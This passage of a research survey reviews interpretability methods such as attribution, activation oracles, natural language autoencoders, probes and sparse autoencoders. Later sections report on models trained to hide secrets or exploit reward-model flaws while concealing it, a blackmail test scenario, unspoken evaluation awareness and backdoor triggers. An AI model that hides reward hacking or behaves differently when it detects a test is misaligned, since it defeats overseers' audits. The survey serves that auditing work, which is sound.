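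Cascone and colleagues compared the method with ten others on four benchmarks where people had marked when each sound occurs. On the first, its overlap with the marked times was 54%, against 42% for the best alternative and 2% for raw attention weights. Overlap only shows that the map looks right to a person, so they also deleted the highlighted regions for 1,025 sounds. The probability of the corresponding words fell to about 40% of its original value on average, and the sound disappeared from 60% of new captions. But the deletions removed over a third of the recording's energy, and the probability of words for other sounds also fell, to about 57%. Only the difference between these two drops is evidence that the method found the right sound.

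Grouping tokens into larger units makes Shapley values practical to compute. *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026) groups a speech model's tokens by type (content, pitch and style), which leaves only eight combinations to test. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) instead calculates a score for each audio and text token, then adds up the absolute values to find each modality's share. Taking absolute values breaks the sum rule, so a modality whose scores mostly cancel can still get a large share.

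### Image patches ranked against words

Attribution methods built for text tend to score image inputs too low. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly counted two dogs in a picture. Two existing methods ranked punctuation and the letters of the answer options among the ten most important inputs, but no image patches.

Their own method, VTRACE, makes two main changes. It first estimates how much each token contributes directly to each later one, and puts these estimates in a matrix $\widehat{W}$. Then it adds up every indirect path through the model's written reasoning, with a factor $\gamma$ that weights paths by length:

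$$R = \gamma\widehat{W} + \gamma^2\widehat{W}^2 + \gamma^3\widehat{W}^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma\widehat{W})^{-1} - I$$

A patch with no direct link to the answer but ten indirect paths worth 0.06 each gets a total score of 0.6. In one picture, an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 patches by direct contribution, 51st when the method followed only the strongest path, and 2nd when it counted all paths.

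The other change uses Shapley values to set the balance between image and text, treating each as a single unit. If replacing the image with padding lowers the answer's log-probability by 2, replacing the text lowers it by 5, and replacing both lowers it by 6, then the image gets $(2 + 6 - 5)/2 = 1.5$ and the text gets 4.5. VTRACE therefore scales the patch scores to make up a quarter of the total.

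Across six visual reasoning benchmarks, VTRACE beat seven other methods on deletion and insertion tests. When Yuan and colleagues left out the indirect paths, the average insertion score for images and text together fell from 0.610 to 0.470. Leaving out the rescaling lowered it only to 0.602, so most of the gain came from following the reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports a similar benefit for text, with wins in all 40 sentence-deletion tests. One weakness of the image tests is that they remove inputs but keep the original reasoning, so a model that has already written "two dogs" can predict "two" without the picture.

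Even a perfect patch score shows only which parts of the input affected the output. To find out what the model detected there, researchers can attribute the output to internal units, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. Zero is a natural baseline for these features because most are inactive on any one input. The choice of attribution method still matters. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares methods by how well the components they rank highest reproduce a text model's behaviour. For attention heads and MLP blocks on addition problems, gradient times input scored 0.14, integrated gradients 1.20 and the paper's own learned method 1.89. On grammatical agreement, the first two were nearly equal.

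### One number for a movement

A robot-control model often outputs a chunk of future movements. With 50 time steps and 7 values per step (typically three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper), it produces 350 numbers, and an attribution can explain only one number at a time. Their sum can hide an input's effect. If an obstacle makes the arm swing 2 cm to the left and later 2 cm back, the sum is unchanged and no effect is attributed to the obstacle. The length of the movement vector would reflect the detour but not its direction, and would mix centimetres with degrees.

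*ATA* (2026) uses the first step of the chunk. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) found that the steps within a chunk attend to the same image and language tokens, which gives some support for treating one step as representative. But attention did very badly as an attribution method in the audio comparison, and steps that attend to the same patch can still use it differently.

Similarity between whole movements can mislead too. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) ran six robot models with an empty instruction and restored the visual activations from a normal run. The resulting actions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the originals, yet the robots completed only 14–80% of tasks. The instruction would seem almost irrelevant if similarity were the attribution target, but success might depend on small differences between the actions, such as when the gripper closes.

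Robot instructions allow a more natural baseline than blank text. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) replaces one verb or noun with another and estimates the effect on the action. In the robot model π0.5, changing the verb had a slightly larger effect than changing the noun. Such a score explains why the robot did one thing rather than another, which is often what an engineer wants to know.

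### When the steps in between are latent thoughts

When a model reasons in latent thoughts instead of words, researchers can still attribute its answer to the prompt, but the scores depend on whether they let the thoughts change. Suppose that erasing a number from a maths problem lowers the answer's log-probability by 3 when the model recomputes its thoughts, but by only 1 when the researcher holds the original thoughts fixed. The total effect is 3, of which 2 depends on the thoughts changing. Adding scores for the thoughts to total scores for the prompt would count that 2 twice.

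Attribution can also treat a latent thought as a single unit, but it then needs a baseline to replace the thought with. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) replaced the thought at one of six steps with zeros in two kinds of latent-reasoning model, Coconut and CODI. For several models, this changed 10–20% or more of the answers to school maths problems, but it mostly changed fewer than 10% on common-sense questions. They also tried five other replacements, including average thoughts and added noise. The same steps tended to matter most each time, but weaker replacements changed fewer answers, so the ranking of steps was more reliable than the size of the effects. Li and colleagues warn that a vector of zeros may be unlike any thought the model normally produces.

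Removing one thought at a time can also miss the combined effect of several thoughts, just as erasure missed "moving". In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) ran small Coconut and CODI models on one problem and patched in thoughts from another. On arithmetic, patching in a single thought did little to restore the other problem's answer, but patching in all of them had a large effect. Removing every thought cut Coconut's accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic, but only from 98.0% to 97.8% on a task about following links in a graph.

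A score for a latent thought gives the size of its effect but not its content, because the thought is a vector rather than a sentence that a person can check, as in written reasoning. *GradCuit* (2026) measures which output words are most sensitive to a set of optimised latent vectors. Connecting words such as "because" and "therefore" came first on all three benchmarks, which *GradCuit* takes as a sign that the vectors mainly guide how the reasoning proceeds. But gradients shrink when a model is almost certain of the next token, as in the film review where the score had reached its ceiling, so connecting words may rank first because they are less predictable than the digits and symbols around them.

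## Describing activations in free text

A lens has to list "black" and "hole" as separate tokens, without showing how they relate. Several newer methods instead have a language model write a phrase, an answer or a whole paragraph about an activation. These methods don't assume that each concept has a single-token name, because the model can write "black hole" as easily as "black". They still assume that words can express what the activation contains.

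Free text also adds a source of error. The model that writes the description, called a verbaliser, has learned a great deal about the world and about how texts usually continue, so it can produce a fluent and plausible description using little information from the activation. Researchers call this confabulation, and most of the dispute over these methods is about how to detect it.

### Inserting an activation into a prompt

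The simplest methods, such as Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) and SelfIE (Chen et al., 2024), need no training. A researcher runs the model on a text, copies the activation at one position, and writes a second prompt with a placeholder, such as the x in "The object x is called". The researcher then runs the model on the second prompt, replaces the activation at the placeholder with the copied one, and lets the model continue the sentence. For the black-hole prompt, the model would ideally continue with "a black hole".

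Patchscopes depends less on shared coordinates than the logit lens does, because the model's own layers process the activation before $W_U$ converts the result into token scores. But the answer varies with the wording of the prompt and the layer that receives the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual scoring procedure of inserting the activation into every layer in turn and counting a success if any output contains the answer. Llama-3.1-8B scored between 21% and 73% on six sets of factual questions under this procedure, but only between 6% and 16% with a single source layer and a single insertion layer.

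### Training a model to answer questions

LatentQA, introduced by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt in 2024, trains the verbaliser on activations paired with questions whose answers are known. For example, a conversation might begin with an instruction to talk like a pirate. The verbaliser receives activations from that conversation and the question "What is the assistant's tone?", and learns to answer correctly.

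Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, scaled this up to about a million examples and called the result an activation oracle. Besides questions about instructions, their oracles practised yes-or-no questions about texts and predicted up to 20 tokens before or after a stretch of activations. Each oracle is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model it reads. Its prompt contains one placeholder per activation, and after the second layer the activation $v_i$ is added to the placeholder's vector $h_i$:

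$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The formula rescales each activation to the length of the placeholder's vector without changing the activation's direction. For example, if the placeholder's vector has length 10, an activation of length 300 shrinks to length 10.

The main tests used models with secrets that did not appear in the text. Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, which used the logit lens. On a Llama model that followed a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. The oracles were not trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle often guesses wrong and doesn't indicate when it is unsure.

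### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

Li and colleagues tested whether a verbaliser needs the activation at all. They gave a plain copy of the same model the original text and the question, with no access to activations. The average scores on the six sets of factual questions were:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| LatentQA training | 64% | 61% |
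| Text and question only | 64% | 68% |

If a model can pass a test by reading the prompt, passing it doesn't show that a verbaliser has found anything beyond the prompt. The activations also contain enough information to recover much of the prompt. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from layer-15 activations, a method called text inversion. An ordinary Llama answering from the reconstructed text again averaged 64%.

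They then taught a target model invented facts about invented people, such as a favourite food that doesn't exist. Neither Patchscopes nor a LatentQA verbaliser recovered any of them. In the reverse experiment, only the verbaliser had learned such facts. It answered "correctly" in 12–50% of cases, although the target's activations could not have contained the answers. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but all of them came from the verbaliser.

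More varied training seems to help somewhat. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with invented people and real foods and sports. Their open-model oracles reached about 14%, compared with 5% for an untrained verbaliser, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles had never learned these facts, so at least some of the information must have come from the activations.

Results are weaker outside such specially trained models. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) applied the released oracles to ordinary reasoning by Qwen3 models. About half of the answers were too vague to be wrong, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations". Others were specific but wrong. While the model worked on a problem about arranging plates, the oracle described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". When asked what number the model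 was about to write, the oracle repeatedly answered 10 or 12, including for a problem whose answer was −8,369.

In their cleanest control, Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen puzzles that were either complete or missing a key fact, and forced it to write the same short phrase in both cases. The oracle read the activations at that phrase and had to determine whether information was missing. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. An oracle sensitive to more than the nearby words should have distinguished them more often, unless those few activations didn't encode that a fact was missing. The one strength the researchers found was that the oracle detected a weak steering vector for "pirate" before the model's text visibly changed. This strength may explain the good results on models with secrets, because fine-tuning can also shift activations in a constant direction.

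In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the poor record to scoring. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question, so accuracy can miss a usable difference between their scores for "Yes" and "No". On one test for sycophancy (agreeing with the user against the evidence), an oracle had 50% accuracy but an AUC of 0.83. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues also measured AUC on their sycophancy test and found only 0.55 to 0.60.

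Bauer and colleagues also retrained the oracle on questions about how the model's own reasoning would continue, which are hard to answer from the preceding text. This retraining, together with activations from more layers and stronger injection, raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. To filter out invented answers, they recommend asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight responses agree. On the secret-word test, this filter raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3% but discarded four-fifths of the cases. Systematic errors can still pass the filter, as the oracle that kept returning 10 might have done.

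Starting an oracle from the model it reads can also give it "blind spots" for particular concepts, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes. An oracle built on a model that has learned to conceal a word is especially bad at finding that word, even in that model's own activations.

### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles can only learn from questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by requiring that the description be good enough to rebuild the activation. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

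- The *verbaliser* receives an activation in place of one word of a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it, using fewer than 500 tokens.
- The *reconstructor* receives only this text. It runs the text through the model's layers up to the one the activation came from, and an affine map turns the result into a vector.

With $h$ as the original activation, scaled to length 1, and $\hat{h}$ as the reconstruction, training minimises the average squared error $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

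$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.8 and the NLA's error is 0.24, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

This objective does not require readable text, and in early runs without preparation, some verbalisers degenerated into gibberish even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a text that stops at a random point and lists what a language model would have to be "thinking about" there. The verbaliser learns to produce this list from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. This alone gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4, but it also means that the verbaliser is first trained on another model's guesses about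 what activations contain.

Reinforcement learning then trains both parts together. For each activation, the verbaliser writes several descriptions, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that gave the best reconstructions. The reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the same descriptions. A penalty limits how far the verbaliser's writing drifts from where it started. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen high-end GPUs.

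FVE is a poor guide to usefulness when comparing NLAs across models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained information known to be in the context. Some improvements during training were also small, such as the Opus NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on one classification test.

### How much of the text is true?

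A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation, but not that each sentence is true. The part that writes the text and the part that reconstructs the activation from it could have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

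Confabulation is a bigger problem. The descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model was reading, and the rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. For example, the NLA described a passage about Korean history as mentioning a chronicle that does not appear in it. Most false claims are similarly wrong in detail but close to the topic. Presumably they persist because naming the wrong chronicle still leads the reconstructor to Korean history. On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The researchers recommend trusting broad themes over details, especially themes that recur at neighbouring positions.

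In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) attributes the weakness to the training objective, which compares each reconstruction with one activation and doesn't require the text to rule out a similar but false description. Denamganaï tested a released NLA by using its reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. The activation's own description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against a copy of itself with one claim made false, it won only 60.2% of the time, which over 35 comparisons is about one and a half standard errors above chance. The test also treats the NLA's original description as true, but these descriptions already contain false claims, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims.

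Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a partial remedy. Near the end of training, they used a language model to reward claims that the text confirmed and penalise claims it contradicted. This made the NLA's checkable claims substantially more accurate with little loss elsewhere, though the NLA became worse at detecting steering vectors. Applying the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. The method works only for claims that can be checked against the text, and auditors mostly want to know about the model's reasoning, which can't be checked this way.

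### What audits have found

NLAs have produced useful leads. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The NLA's descriptions referred to the user as a native Russian speaker even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. It is hard to think of a question to an oracle that would have uncovered this.

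Researchers can also edit the descriptions to test cause and effect. Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit-related words in the description to mouse-related ones, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the line then ended with "mouse" or "house". In another test, the model gave even numbers when asked for odd ones, because the prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme, because the edit did not contain the word that the model produced. But the model's original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

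The most demanding test was an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because its training data included descriptions of a fictional research paper that listed a preference for chocolate among these flaws. An AI auditor won if it worked out that the model's quirks all came from exploiting such flaws. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, auditors without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% with other tools. Descriptions from an NLA trained at a later layer included individual quirks but not their common cause.

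The NLA in this game started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had also learned about the fictional paper. Li and colleagues' objection therefore applies, because the verbaliser may have supplied the explanation from its own knowledge. This matters for the claim that the model was using what it knew about the paper while writing the recipe, but hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned.

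Bazzani and Mossing compared descriptions with the original text more directly. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 phrasings of each question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The descriptions revealed information that Qwen could not report when asked. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was even more accurate from the text alone, which limits the practical value of this result.

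Descriptions did not keep getting better at conveying other information as training continued. One test measured whether the NLA's descriptions revealed when a misleading mark next to a wrong option had changed Qwen's answer, as it sometimes did. Scores stopped rising after the first 100 of 500 training steps. On maths problems, descriptions named a plausible solution method less often in late training than at step 100, even though reconstruction kept improving. Repeating the text is one way to reconstruct an activation, so the training objective can favour it over describing the model's reasoning.

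### Does the model know it is being tested?

Models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test, but their responses don't always mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this unspoken evaluation awareness by generating text descriptions of the activations at 50 random positions in each of Opus 4.6's responses. They counted a response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. In a scenario that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, one description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic reports signs of awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations.

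No one can directly observe what the model recognised, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards representing a test and fell when they steered it away. More realistic prompts generally lowered it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a representation of artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would respond the same way. The measure also missed clear cases. In the blackmail scenario, it showed less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, and descriptions of positions right next to a written suspicion did not mention that suspicion.

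In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026), Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, but not to mention the evaluation in its written reasoning. The presence or absence of the symbol gave them a label for each response. They then tested whether probes, the J-lens and an activation oracle could predict the symbol from earlier activations. All three tools were built using the original Qwen, so none had been trained on the symbol's meaning.

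These are the AUCs at the last position before the model starts to reason, for the best version of each tool:

| Benchmark | J-lens | Probe | Oracle | Oracle without its training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 | 0.431 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 | 0.196 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 | 0.294 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
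| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 | 0.362 |

The J-lens score compares the total probability of an extended list of words about evaluation with that of words about deployment. With a different word list, the median was only 0.531, so the choice of words affected the result more than the choice between the J-lens and the oracle. The oracle had to choose between "evaluation" and "deployment", so its score measures how well it classifies and doesn't test its free-text descriptions.

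BBH should carry little weight because the first word of its prompts, "Answer" or "Make", predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. A tool could score well just by detecting that word. Without BBH, the medians are 0.657 for the J-lens, 0.562 for the oracle and 0.527 for the probe. Most of the J-lens's lead comes from WildChat. The oracle was slightly ahead on EvalAwareBench, but the confidence intervals overlap, and none of the tools beat chance on Triggers.

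The last column makes the oracle's training look more useful than it was. An AUC of 0.196 is far from chance, because it ranks the cases in reverse and flipping the answers would give 0.804. The column also uses the version of the question that suited the trained oracle. When Donnelly and colleagues picked the best of the same 18 versions for the untrained model, its median was 0.580, compared with 0.632 for the oracle. They did not test NLAs. They conclude that none of the tools they tested reliably detects unspoken awareness, even in a model that mostly reacts to obvious cues such as a multiple-choice format.

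### Activations that do not come from text

The studies above all read activations from text, and none includes tests on image patches, sound or robot actions. For image patches, the closest alternative method retrieves existing phrases instead of writing new ones. Bauer and colleagues expect oracles to be particularly valuable for models that reason in latent thoughts, but did not test them on such a model. At least one developer has trained a version of GPT-2 to answer questions about its own latent thoughts, although there seem to be no published accuracy figures.

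Whether a verbaliser trained on text would work on such activations probably depends on how similar they are to its training data. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested four models and found that an NLA usually works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its model without retraining. But when Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it answered at most 20% of the questions correctly on any of the six sets. Llama scored 41–84% when reading its own activations.

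Training a new verbaliser for each kind of input would also require new data. An NLA's warm start uses a summary of the text before each activation. For a picture or a sound, a caption could replace the summary, and people could check the resulting descriptions against the original. A latent thought has no text, picture or sound to summarise, so both the warm start and the check for false claims would need another source of truth.

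## Probes, sparse features, native decoders and interventions

Lenses and verbalisers return words, which is awkward when the vector under study comes from a sound or a movement. Four other families of method work on vectors of any origin and don't need a vocabulary, but each still needs a person to supply meaning at some point:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What a person supplies |
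|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations with labels | A predicted label for each new activation | The labels |
| Sparse autoencoder | Many unlabelled activations | A few active features for each activation | A name for each feature |
| Native decoder | An intermediate state | An image, a sound or a video | A description of the result |
| Patching or ablation | Activations from one or two runs | A change in the model's output | The inputs to compare and the output to measure |

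### Probes

To train a probe for parts of speech, a researcher runs the model on sentences in which people have tagged every word, saves the activation at each word, and fits a matrix and a constant that predict the tag:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b)$$

Training a probe doesn't change the model. Adding hidden layers to the probe lets it find information encoded in more complicated ways. People supply the labels instead of taking them from $W_U$, so "rising pitch" or "gripper about to close" would work as well as "noun".

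High accuracy can be misleading because the probe may learn the task by itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to answer "verb" whenever it recognises "walk", whatever the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They gave each word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe to predict these tags. Grammar is no help with random tags, so the probe has to memorise them. They call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. These are their results for ELMo, an early language model:

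| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe's large hidden layer barely improved accuracy on real tags but made memorising much easier. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that it makes individual words easier to recognise.

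Control tasks also have problems. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best model for such a task just memorises each word's tag, so the task may look little like natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes counting a probe's complexity against it, so that a property scores well only if a simple probe can extract it.

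Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, because nothing in the probe's training involves the later layers. Amnesic probing tests for use by removing the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction $w$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If $w$ is (1, 0), for example, the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). If the model then does worse on a task, it probably relied on something along that direction. If its performance doesn't change, it may still use the information, because Barez and colleagues point out that it may hold another copy elsewhere.

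A probe can be a useful detector even without evidence that the model uses the information it detects. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. The researchers took activations from prompts that asked "Are you doing something dangerous?" and subtracted the average for the answer "no" from the average for "yes". Projecting new activations onto this difference identified the triggered behaviour with an AUC above 0.99, although the prompts contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. But the researchers had trained the behaviour into the models, and it separated the activations unusually clearly.

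### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}} h + b_{\mathrm{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{out}} z + b_{\mathrm{out}}$$

The first formula is the encoder. Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature, and $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. The second formula rebuilds the activation by adding up the active features' directions, which are the columns of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$. In the standard version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength:

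$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two can rebuild it with strengths of 3 and 4 and a penalty of $7\lambda$. The third can rebuild it alone with a strength of 5 and a penalty of $5\lambda$, so training favours it. The penalty also makes strengths too small. With $\lambda = 1$, the best strength for the third direction is 4.5 instead of 5. Newer designs avoid this by limiting the number of active features directly. Top-k SAEs keep only the $k$ strongest features, and JumpReLU SAEs set a feature to zero unless it passes a learned threshold.

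Training a sparse autoencoder produces numbered directions, or features, without names. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) named them with a common automated procedure. For each feature, they collected up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly and had a language model write a short description. A second model used the description to predict which of 100 passages activated the feature, when half of them did. The second model's accuracy is the feature's interpretability score. Because the name comes from the input passages and not from token scores, it can be longer than one token, such as "black hole".

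If the inputs are sounds, someone has to listen to 15 clips instead of reading 15 passages. The feature may be active for only a few hundredths of a second in each. A clip that short may be unrecognisable, but a longer one includes other sounds that could have activated the feature. Similarly, 15 videos of a robot's gripper closing on a cup might also share a table and a camera angle, and the feature could be responding to either of those. The viewer can test a guess by changing one thing at a time, for instance by repeating the movement without the cup. A model that handles sound or video could help label features, but it would misname those for qualities it can't detect. Some features may have no short name, so the clips have to serve as the label.

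A feature with a plausible name can also stay inactive on inputs the name covers. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that doesn't activate on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. They also report that SAEs trained with different random seeds often share fewer than half of their features, so an SAE's list of features is only one of several possible lists.

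### SAEs against simpler methods

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether SAE features make better probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They used 113 yes-or-no datasets, mainly with activations from Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they trained a linear probe on the SAE features that differed most between the two classes, and five kinds of ordinary classifier on the raw activations. They then chose the method that did best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

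With plentiful data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no overall benefit when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were noisy. When the test data differed from the training data, for example in language, they often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

SAEs were also not competitive at detecting concepts or steering towards them in *AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), even though the concepts came from the SAEs' own feature labels. One of the best detection methods was difference-in-means, the subtraction of averages that MacDiarmid and colleagues used. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning.

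In a survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) cite a similar result for making Llama-3.1-8B answer in a chosen language. Difference-in-means scored 84.5 on raw activations and 42.3 on SAE features. They caution that the two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

Poor labels may be part of the problem. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched SAE features to the tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to Stack Exchange posts. Steering with these features came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but fell short of prompting. However, they tested only the 50 best matches from a pool they had filtered for likely steering ability. Their result shows that SAEs contain some good steering features, but a researcher with a particular concept in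 mind may not find one for it.

Korznikov and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether SAEs find the features a model uses. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, and trained four SAE designs on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones, and the top-k design recovered 43%.

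SAEs trained on real activations with some parts kept random scored about as well as normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). But the restriction behind the editing score was loose. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with some useful direction. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so these SAEs could still learn a lot.

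With completely fixed random directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The probing score barely changed, because some of the tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance. A high probing score is therefore weak evidence of what an SAE has learned.

The probing and steering comparisons all start with a known concept, which suits methods that use labels. The strongest remaining reason to use SAEs is to find concepts that nobody thought to look for, which these benchmarks don't measure.

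### Native decoders

The logit lens sends a middle-layer vector through the model's output step. In a system that produces pictures, the same approach gives a picture. Text-to-image systems commonly have a text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, and a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into an image under the guidance of those vectors. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, took the vectors for the whole prompt from an intermediate layer of the encoder, applied the encoder's final normalisation, and gave the result to the diffusion model:

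$$\mathrm{image} = \mathrm{Diff}\big(\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The method needs no training. In Deep Floyd, one of the two systems tested, prompts for a single object began to give correct images between layers 4 and 16. Adding a colour delayed this to layers 16–20, and prompts with two coloured objects needed layers 20–24. Images from earlier layers often contained the right objects in the wrong relation. For "A cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud. A readout of the words "cake" and "cloud" could not distinguish that from a cake on a cloud.

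The images also helped explain errors. For "A green cat and a blue rocket", each object appeared correctly at a different intermediate layer, but the final image did not combine them. For "A black bird and a green bear", the bear was black at every layer.

A person or a model still has to interpret the images. Toker and colleagues collected about 66,560 answers to questions such as whether an object appeared, 37% of them from GPT-4V, a model that accepts images. The method also decodes whole layers, so it doesn't show what each attention head contributes. Like the logit lens, it assumes that layers share coordinates, so an unrecognisable image from an early layer doesn't prove that the concept is missing.

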